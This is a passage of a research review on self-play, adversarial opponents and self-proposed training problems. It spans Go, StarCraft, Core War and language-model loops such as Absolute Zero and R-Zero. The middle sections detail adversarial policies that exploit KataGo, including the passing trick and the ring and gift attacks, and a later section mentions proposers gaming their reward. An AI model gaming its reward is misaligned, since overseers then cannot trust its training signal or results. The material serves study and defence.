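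Competition led the learners to useful behaviour, while the curious agents needed a person to specify which kinds of novelty mattered. But the comparison is narrow, because a curiosity reward gives an agent no reason to build a shelter, and Baker and colleagues did not train a lone agent on increasingly difficult building tasks, which would be closer to Jiang's method.

To test whether the skills were useful elsewhere, the researchers trained the agents further on five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the curious agents and agents that started from scratch on three of them: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping track of how many boxes had gone behind a wall. They learned to build a shelter around an object more slowly than agents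 that started from scratch, although the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of rounds building shelters. Their skill seems to have been closely tied to the game where they learned it.

### Does a copy count as another agent?

If "another agent" means a separate decision-maker whose behaviour affects what the learner faces, a copy clearly meets the second part of that definition, because its behaviour affects what the learner faces. In Go, White's moves block Black's plans even when a copy of Black chooses them.

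It is harder to say whether a copy is separate from the learner. It chooses moves to make the learner lose, and the learner can't control them. In hide-and-seek, each agent also sees only what is in its own view, so two copies can have different information about the same room. But both sides use the same parameters, so the copy has no skill that the learner lacks, and it changes whenever the learner does.

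In their main experiments, Baker and colleagues used one set of parameters for all the agents. When they gave each agent its own set, the same six stages appeared, but training took more rounds. In that world, the arms race required agents with opposing goals, but they did not have to be separate learners.

Leibo and colleagues treat self-play as a source of exogenous challenges, which come from outside the learner. That makes sense if the learner is the player on one side of the board, but not if it is the whole program, which plays both sides.

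It seems reasonable to count a copy as an adversary but not as an outside agent. On that view, AlphaGo Zero is consistent with the claim that a learner needs an adversary. It contradicts the claim that a mind without contact with others must stagnate, at least up to a superhuman level in Go. It is also evidence against the claim that the adversary must differ from the learner, although the program may still have blind spots.

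### Hillis's evolving test cases

An opponent can be much simpler than a copy and still drive improvement. In 1990, W. Daniel Hillis published an experiment with sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that must sort any input. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. The shortest known network for 16 numbers, which M. W. Green designed in 1969, had 60 comparisons.

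Hillis started with a large population of networks and scored each one on how well it sorted a sample of test lists. The better networks produced offspring with small changes, and the process repeated for many generations. When the tests did not evolve, the shortest correct network had 65 comparisons.

He then let the tests evolve too. Sets of test lists gained points when networks failed to sort them, so the tests that survived were hard for the current networks. The shortest network now had 61 comparisons, four fewer than before and one more than Green's.

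Hillis saw two reasons for the difference. First, networks could no longer settle into a mediocre design, because tests evolved that exposed its weaknesses. Second, the evolved tests made better use of computing time, since most networks soon sort most lists correctly and easy tests then give no useful information. Checking a network completely takes 65,536 tests, one for every arrangement of sixteen zeros and ones, which was too slow to do for every network in every generation.

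Hillis's tests were lists of numbers, which make no decisions, so it is hard to call them agents. They were still adversarial, because selection favoured tests that made the networks fail. His result is therefore evidence that challenges help more when they adapt to the learner's weaknesses, but it doesn't show that they must come from another agent. The result also relied on human design, because Hillis started every network with the same first 32 comparisons as the best networks then known.

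### Language models that play games

For language models, the harder question is whether playing against a copy teaches anything beyond the game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three two-player text games: tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game about trading resources. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1, with 0 for both in a draw.

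The two sides in a game are not always equal. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the player who moves first has an advantage. The method therefore keeps a running average of the rewards for each side in each game and subtracts it from that side's rewards. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote almost nothing except its move.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, that were unrelated to the games. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores in percent.

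| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the highest average every time. The gains were large for the three "base" models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but only 2.0 and 1.4 points for the other two. This fits the view that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable.

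To explain the improvement in mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for three habits of reasoning in the models' games and in their solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions, and looked for patterns in 35 percent of games and 45 percent of solutions. They calculated expected values, which is natural in poker, in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions. The habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose. This suggests that the habits carried over from the games, but the models had also been trained on plenty of mathematics that proceeds by cases, so the games may have encouraged a habit they already had.

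Some of the gain may have come from learning something even more basic. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model won 0.2 percent of its games of Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling, against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6 percent, the same as an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Tic-tac-toe involves no chance, so the model had probably learned something like how to give a valid answer.

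### Copies against fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also replaced the copy with opponents that did not learn. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against two existing language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner improved for a while and then levelled off, with smaller final gains on the reasoning tests than self-play produced. This is the study's most direct evidence that a changing opponent helps.

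The win rates are weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues suggest. The learner trained against Gemini won 0 percent of its games against it at step 16, 37.5 percent at step 128 and 62.5 percent at step 384. The learner trained by self-play won between 50 and 53 percent of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier. They conclude that the first learner was exploiting a fixed opponent while the second kept learning. But a learner that wins 62.5 percent of its games still has a lot of room to improve against that opponent. And a learner that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its earlier self, an ambiguity that Baker and colleagues had pointed out for self-play in general.

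The experiment also changed two things at once. Gemini didn't adapt, and it was far too strong at the beginning, when the learner lost every game. Training against a series of fixed opponents, each slightly stronger than the last, would show whether the learner needs an opponent that learns or only one of suitable strength.

### Attempts to build on SPIRAL

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) got a less impressive result when they reran SPIRAL for their paper *Stratagem*. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with SPIRAL's published code, and its score on AMC-23, a set of 40 problems from American mathematics competitions, fell from 50 to 45 percent. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 percent on the same test. The drop amounts to only two problems, and Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap of more than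 16 points between the two trained models, so the benefit may depend on details of the training or testing.

Their criticism is that winning is too crude a signal. A poker player can win by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is no use in mathematics, or by listing the cases and calculating expected values, which is. The reward is the same for both. They therefore had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in the games and changed the training signal to

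A′ = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where A is SPIRAL's reward after subtracting the running average, φ is higher for reasoning that would apply outside the game, and ψ is positive if the reasoning deepens from move to move and negative if it gets worse. AMC-23 then rose to 60 percent. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the score rose from 10 percent before training to 20, a difference of three problems. If these gains are real, they came from adding the judgement of a different model to the result of the game, so playing a copy had left something out.

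In *GameSmith*, Li and colleagues addressed the small number of games by having a language model write 26 new ones. A second model programmed each game independently from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game for which the two versions ever gave different results. A larger model then played the games against itself. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate it, then played against itself.

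Over 13 sets of reasoning questions, the average score rose 17 points, from 45.5 to 62.5 percent, after the model imitated a larger teacher, and another 2.4 points, to 64.9, after it played against a copy of itself. Most of the first gain did not depend on games, because the same amount of non-game reasoning material from the same teacher brought the average to 60.8. Self-play might have added more if it had come first, when the model had more left to learn. Li and colleagues found that the benefit outside the games grew with the number of different kinds of game, which a copy can't increase just by playing better.

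## Must the opponents differ from the learner?

A learner can beat its previous version every time without improving overall. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and each new version is the best reply to the one before it. The second version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock, just like the first.

In 1951 George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each new version plays the best reply to the average of all earlier versions instead of to the latest one. Starting from rock again, the second version plays paper. The history is now half rock and half paper, so paper is still the best reply and the third version plays it too. Scissors is then as good a reply as paper. If the learner switches whenever another move does equally well, it next plays scissors three times, rock three times, paper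 three times and so on. After 100 versions, the history contains 34 of rock and 33 each of paper and scissors. Against a player who picks a version from that history at random, an opponent can average at most about one more win than loss in every hundred games.

Over its history, the first learner also plays each move a third of the time, but this is the best mixture only because the game is symmetrical. If a win with rock counts double, the best mixture is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, and fictitious play approaches it. A learner that answers only its latest copy still plays each move equally often, and an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of a third of a point per game against that equal mixture.

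In fictitious play, the learner responds only to its own past versions. Mathematicians have proved that in two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies, the average of these versions approaches a mix of strategies that no opponent can exploit. So in principle, the learner needs to remember its past versions but doesn't need opponents that differ from it. However, the proof assumes that the learner finds the best reply at every step, which is easy in a game with three moves. In Go, training finds only a reply somewhat better than what the program already does, and may never find an unusual strategy that would beat the program.

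### Skill and style

Most games mix skill with something like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every game of the kind in their title is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player v has a rating f(v), and its result against a player w is

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others.

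Suppose A beats B by three points on average, B beats C by three, and A and C draw. Averaging each player's margins over the group, with a zero for playing itself, gives ratings of 1, 0 and −1. Those ratings predict that A beats B by one point, B beats C by one and A beats C by two. Subtracting these predictions from the actual margins leaves A beating B by two, B beating C by two and C beating A by two, the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

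Self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This is true of the transitive part of a game but not of the cyclic part, where A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A. Such cycles occur even among strong Go programs. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found them between versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen.

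Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two games in which strategies often beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. A 5-5-0 split loses to 6-0-4, which loses to 0-4-6, which loses to 5-5-0. Self-play did worst of four methods given the same training budget. The best method kept a population of players and trained the useful ones against those they already beat or tied. Training them against players they lost to would have made the population less varied, because a rock player that learns to beat paper becomes more like scissors.

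The comparison disadvantaged self-play by using only its final version but whole populations from the other methods. When the researchers kept every version from self-play, it slightly outperformed two of the other three methods in Blotto, though it still came last in the second game. So much of self-play's weakness in Blotto came from discarding old versions. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) makes the related point that methods that fail to discover varied strategies get trapped in cycles that opponents can easily exploit.

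### Why variety matters most at middling skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy share a structure shaped like a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width at each height represents how many styles at that skill level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where many styles work against some opponents and fail against others. It narrows again at the tip, where style matters little and the better player usually wins.

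They also proved that some of the cycles are enormous. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through its moves before the result is settled. Then there can be 2ⁿ strategies, each with its own number. Players use their opening moves to announce their strategies' numbers, look up the pair in a shared table, and win or lose on purpose to produce the result listed there. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. By this argument, Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But no sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof doesn't show that a learner will run into such cycles.

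Czarnecki and colleagues' simulations are more informative about learning. For each of several games, they collected about 1,000 players, mostly search programs of different strengths. They simulated a learner that keeps a population of a fixed size, starting with the weakest players. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the population on average, always choosing the weakest such player to make the test demanding. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest players in almost every experiment.

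*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in games people played on two internet servers. In that study, training converged when the starting population had at least 50 strategies, because groups of strategies that beat one another in cycles were seldom much larger than that.

If games do have this shape, a learner's need for variety depends on where it starts. A program that looks ahead or imitates people starts well above the middle, where it has fewer styles to cover. This may be why AlphaGo Zero, which searched before every move, could reach a superhuman level by playing only itself.

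### AlphaStar's league

In 2019 DeepMind used a deliberately varied population of AI players to master StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. Styles of play counter one another. An early attack beats a player who has invested everything in the economy, a strong defence beats the early attack, and a player who invests in the economy outgrows the defender. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), a preliminary version played two of the world's top players that January. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the final version reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and was rated above 99.8 percent of officially ranked players.

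Every agent in AlphaStar's league started as a network trained to imitate human games, and then continued with reinforcement learning. For each race there was one main agent, the one DeepMind wanted to be strong. One main exploiter looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and two league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes who played whom:

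| Agent | Opponents in training |
|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all the frozen copies |
| Main exploiter | The main agents |
| League exploiter | All the frozen copies |

An exploiter only needs to find one trick that the main agent can't handle; it doesn't have to be a good all-round player. Once the exploiter finds one, the main agent will keep meeting that trick in the frozen copies, so it has to learn a reply and can't safely forget it. After adding a copy, the exploiter could return to the human-imitating network and start again, looking for a different trick.

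The exploiters started from the same point as the main agent, so they differed from it mainly in their goal and their choice of opponents. A system can therefore produce its own opponents that differ from the learner. Once the league had the human games, it needed no outside opponents.

We can't tell from AlphaStar's rank how much the exploiters contributed, because human games helped too. Training started from those games, and later a penalty kept the agents from straying too far from human play. According to Czarnecki and colleagues' account, human examples and varied opponents can partly replace each other, because an agent that starts with human strategies has fewer weak styles to work through. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that each pursue a specified goal and are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. This suggests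 that a challenger's value depends on how well it searches for weaknesses, and that being different may not be enough.

### How a superhuman Go program lost

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned through much the same loop of search and self-play as AlphaGo Zero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary started from random play and learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with an early, weaker version and moving on to harder ones as its win rate rose. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in ordinary self-play assumes that its opponent chooses moves as it would itself.

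A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

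The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired program. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this adversary forms a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring in turn. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't defend it in time. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the stones.

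With 4,096 simulations per move, more than enough for superhuman play, the original KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to this adversary. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. Wang and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the idea that such cycles fade away as skill rises. Czarnecki and colleagues' simulations were unlikely to reveal such a case, because their Go example used a 3-by-3 board and their players came from ordinary search programs, none of which had trained to exploit a particular opponent.

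One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an internet server. The attack worked even when the researcher gave the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. These players all differed from KataGo, but they weren't systematically searching for ways to make it fail. The adversary found the weakness because its training rewarded nothing except beating KataGo.

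The standard measure of such weakness is exploitability, the most that any opponent σ could gain against a player π:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result, and v is the result it would get if both sides played perfectly. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, but each successful adversary gives a lower bound on it. Self-play made KataGo far stronger than people on average without any outside challenger, but left it highly exploitable. KataGo therefore didn't need different opponents to improve its average play, but becoming less exploitable seems to require an opponent that looks for errors the learner and its copies share.

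### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the surrounding attack was under way. The original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50 percent more training, and it won 47 percent of games against a KataGo network from May 2023, using a slightly different version of the attack.

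Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks with this defence and tried two others. In one, an adversary learned to beat KataGo, and KataGo then trained by playing 18 percent of its games against that adversary and 82 percent against itself. The researchers ran nine rounds of this.

The other defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, so it might misjudge a large ring of stones. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program learned only from games against itself and, by their estimate, reached the level of top human players.

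New adversaries beat all three kinds of program. The table shows the percentage of games they won and how many simulations the defending program used per move.

| Defence | Adversary | Simulations | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56 |
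| Nine rounds against adversaries | Final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | New adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

The "gift" attack was new. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating an earlier board then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. All the other adversaries in the table used some form of ring.

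The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more. After nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But an attack that used a ring of a different size, or one with different stones inside it, could still beat it. To a person these variations are hardly different, and a novice can learn to defend against them. Playing opponents unlike itself exposed KataGo's errors, but it learned to counter particular attacks without learning a general defence. More rounds might have helped, but over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

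The transformer had the same weakness, so convolution can't be its only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that meets only an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may never explore positions that both sides misjudge. That is plausible, but they also leave open the possibility that deep learning more generally is at fault. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train an equally strong Go program against a varied population, perhaps with exploiters like AlphaStar's, and then attack it in the same way.

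Tseng and colleagues still reported in the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, that no defence had withstood adversaries that adapted to it. No later paper appears to have reported a complete defence, though KataGo's newest networks may be harder to beat than the ones they tested. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, cites the attack and describes MADRID, a method that finds such weaknesses with less computation by searching directly for situations in which a program fails, without training an adversary. If this works widely, a good search may be enough to expose a learner's weaknesses without a second learner.

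### Programs that fight their ancestors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evolving programs gain from competing with their own predecessors. The programs played Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash, for example by writing a fatal instruction where an opponent is about to run. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the programs and suggested changes, and battles determined which versions survived. As in AlphaEvolve, the language model itself didn't change.

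The researchers first evolved a program against each of 294 human-written programs, for 1,000 steps each. For 96.3 percent of the human-written programs, at least one evolved program could win or tie. But a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 percent of them on average, because it had learned mainly to beat its own target.

They then let the opponents change. Each of 96 runs began with a different human-written program as the target. Each later round evolved a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds, and the researchers varied how many past winners it faced. They tested the evolved programs against 317 human-written programs not used in the evolution.

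The share of human programs that an evolved program could beat or tie rose over the rounds, even when it had to face only the latest winner. Since the first round is evolution against a fixed target, the later programs had become more general than programs evolved that way. One of the best beat or tied 84.5 percent of the human programs. The main effect of making programs face up to ten past winners instead of one was to reduce the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners by 77 percent.

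Some of the gain may have come from longer search, because each round started with the previous winners, while the programs evolved against a fixed target had only one round. A fairer comparison would run evolution against a fixed target for the same total number of steps. Still, once a program reliably beats its only target, further steps don't select for generality.

A human wrote the first opponent, but every later one was an ancestor of the program it faced and came from the same language model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that programs can improve by competing against their earlier versions than that they need outside opponents. Variety among the candidates also mattered. The method grouped candidates by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best in each group, so a weak but unusual program could survive and lead to something better.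 When the researchers made all candidates compete for a single place, evolution produced worse programs, especially in later rounds.

The changes also slowed. Separate runs drifted towards similar behaviour, although their code remained different. Kumar and colleagues found the trend weak and visible only across many runs. The method itself causes some of the slowdown, because each new winner joins a longer list of opponents and so changes the challenge less.

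The 317 human programs in the final test were varied, but nobody had designed them to defeat the evolved ones. KataGo had also done very well against such opponents before Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat it.

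## Can a language model keep improving by setting its own problems?

In games such as Go or Core War, a player faces new problems whenever the opponent changes. A language model that practises on a fixed list of problems gets no new ones, and it learns nothing more from a problem once it always solves it. Several research groups have therefore had models write their own problems. The model acts as both the proposer, which sets a problem, and the solver, which tries to answer it.

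A model can set problems that it can't yet solve, because many problems are easier to make than to solve. For example, it can write a short computer program, run it on an input of its choice, and ask which input produced the result. The solver then has to work backwards from the result, which is often harder than running the program. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that this difference in difficulty gives the solver something to learn. If the difference is too large, the solver can learn no more from the problem than from noise.

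### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop of this kind around the programming language Python. Each problem involves a program, an input, and the output the program produces from it. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so an input of 3 gives 7. In one kind of problem, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In a second, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. In a third, it sees a few pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

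The same language model proposes the problems and solves them. As proposer, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the answer. The system rejects a program that crashes, uses packages that could damage the computer, or gives a different output when run again. Valid problems go into a store, which began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. Before writing a new problem, the proposer sees several from the store and an instruction to write something different.

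Python also marks the solver's answers. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt each problem several times and works out its success rate, s. The proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never solves. The reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.75 for two and 0.5 for four. A solver usually learns most from problems it solves about half the time, so the rule doesn't quite reward the proposer for the problems that help the solver most.

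The proposer is only partly an adversary. It gains when the solver fails, as an opponent in chess does, but it gets nothing if the solver fails every time.

### What the models gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems that the models had not practised on during the loop. The table shows average percentage scores before and after the loop for three models that Alibaba had already specialised for coding. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

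| Parameters | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |

Larger models gained more overall, but the trend comes entirely from mathematics. In coding, the largest model gained slightly less than the smallest. Practice with small programs helped surprisingly much with mathematics. Some of that gain may come from ability the models already had but didn't use, since the largest model started out worse at mathematics than the middle one. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points overall, compared with 4.5 when another method trained it on problems from people.

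The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model that other researchers had trained on human-supplied problems, which used 57,000 of them. So a model can do without human-supplied problems at this stage of its training. The "zero" in the method's name refers only to this stage, because all of these models had first learned from a great deal of human text and code.

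Zhao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using a general 7-billion-parameter model that the full method had improved from 39.8 to 46.8 percent. When they trained only the solver's role, the model still reached 45.4 percent, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't depend on rewarding the proposer. When they stopped showing the proposer earlier problems, the score was 43.8 percent. Prompting the proposer for variety seems to have mattered more than rewarding it for difficulty.

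The unrewarded proposer still used the model's latest parameters, so it could change as the solver learned. This experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a proposer stays the same.

### Marking by majority vote

Absolute Zero works only with problems that Python can mark. Chengsong Huang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues wanted a method for subjects without a reliable checker, and proposed one in *R-Zero* (2025). It uses two copies of a model, one as proposer and one as solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If p is the share of answers that agree with the key, the proposer's reward is

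r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions at once. Leaving out the penalty, the two rules compare as follows:

| Success rate (Absolute Zero) or agreement (*R-Zero*) | Absolute Zero's reward | *R-Zero*'s reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's rule looks better matched to what a solver can learn from, because the reward peaks when p is one half. But p measures only agreement among the solver's answers, and it can't be 0 because at least one answer always matches the key. When the majority is wrong, the solver learns the wrong answer, as in TTRL, which also used majority votes. The proposer is rewarded for this too. If half of the solver's answers are the same wrong number, the proposer earns the full reward of 1, whereas in Absolute Zero, Python would have marked that number wrong.

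R-Zero also trains the solver mainly on questions where about half of its answers agree. The majority answer is less reliable in these cases than when nearly all the answers agree, so the questions that look most instructive are also among those most likely to have a wrong answer key.

The method nevertheless works at first. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a 4-billion-parameter model. R-Zero raised the model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 48.9 percent, while Absolute Zero raised it to 46.5. The comparison slightly favours R-Zero because its training questions were mathematical, but it suggests that a model can improve for a few rounds without an exact checker.

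### Fifteen rounds of R-Zero

Wang and colleagues then ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, training the proposer and then the solver in each round. At five points, they had the solver write eight answers to each of 500 mathematics problems kept out of training. The table shows how often a single answer was right, how often at least one of the eight was right, and the average number of different correct lines of reasoning among the eight.

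| Round | One answer right (percent) | At least one of eight right (percent) | Different correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4. Wang and colleagues say the decline began in round 9, but by their figures accuracy had already fallen almost five points by round 8. By round 15, it was much lower than in round 2. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the key, so some of the loss could reflect changes in how the model wrote its answers. But the number of different correct solutions also fell by nearly half after round 4, which a change of format would not easily explain.

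The usual warning signs did not reveal the decline. The variation in rewards, the randomness of the model's choices and the variety of its wording rose and fell without any clear pattern. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called learnable information gain, which tracks how much new material each round contains.

After each round, they train a separate small language model to predict that round's questions and answers as ordinary text. They then use it to score the next round. The score for a piece of text is the small model's average prediction error per token, which is low for text that resembles the previous round and high for unfamiliar text. The gain in round t is

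C_t = (average score of round t) − (average score of round t − 1)

with the small model from round t − 1 scoring both. If the old text scores 1.2 and the new text 1.5, the gain is 0.3. If the proposer and solver are only repeating themselves, the two averages are about equal and the gain is near zero.

If the small model fitted the previous round perfectly, the gain would equal

KL(D_t ‖ D_{t−1}) + H(D_t) − H(D_{t−1})

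where D_t is the distribution of text in round t. The KL term measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and H measures how varied each distribution is. So the gain can be near zero even when the text has changed, if it has also become less varied.

In the R-Zero run, the gain fell to about zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues ran six methods in all, and each improved, levelled off and then got worse. For every method, the gain dropped below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Their methods included Absolute Zero, which uses an exact checker. This suggests that an exact checker alone doesn't prevent the decline.

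The measure can warn of a problem, but its name overstates what it measures. Random digits would count as a large gain because they are hard to predict, even though nobody could learn anything from them. The measure also compares each round only with the one before, so a proposer that alternated between algebra and geometry would seem to produce something new every time.

Stopping when the gain stayed low for two rounds avoided most of the damage. Across the six runs, average accuracy was 46.3 percent with this rule and 39.0 percent without it. But stopping doesn't improve a model further. Wang and colleagues instead added outside problems at that point, choosing new ones that resembled the model's mistakes, and their best version rose from 53.6 to 55.7 percent on the seven mathematics tests.

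### Why do these loops stall?

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations. The proposer may learn to game its reward, writing problems that have the right success rate but teach nothing useful. The problems and solutions may become too alike. Or the solver may train on majority answers that are wrong.

The R-Zero run gives good evidence for a loss of variety. As training went on, the solver used fewer ways of solving each problem, and it could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved at least once in eight attempts. Zhao and colleagues' experiment also supports this explanation, because their model did worse when the proposer couldn't see what it had already written. But a loss of variety could also be a symptom, since a proposer that has found one trick that earns reward will keep using it.

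Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, address false majorities by keeping a question only if its most common answer has a clear lead. They would drop a question whose answers split 50–40, but could keep one where 50 percent agree and the rest are scattered. Their method also records why the solver fails and directs new questions at those weaknesses until the solver answers them consistently. It had the highest average accuracy over nine tests for each of three solvers. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the voting rule contributed. An answer with a clear lead can also be wrong if the model has a consistent misconception.

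Chen and colleagues describe a study that found two requirements for self-play to avoid collapse: controlling which problems enter the training data and tying the reward to something real. The study concluded that self-play normally collapses when either requirement isn't met. This fits the idea that the explanations work together. For instance, if a solver's answers become less varied, a wrong majority gets larger and looks more certain.

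Researchers can separate the explanations by using a checker that can't accept a false answer. If the loop still stalls, false majorities can't be the whole cause.

### Self-play with a guide

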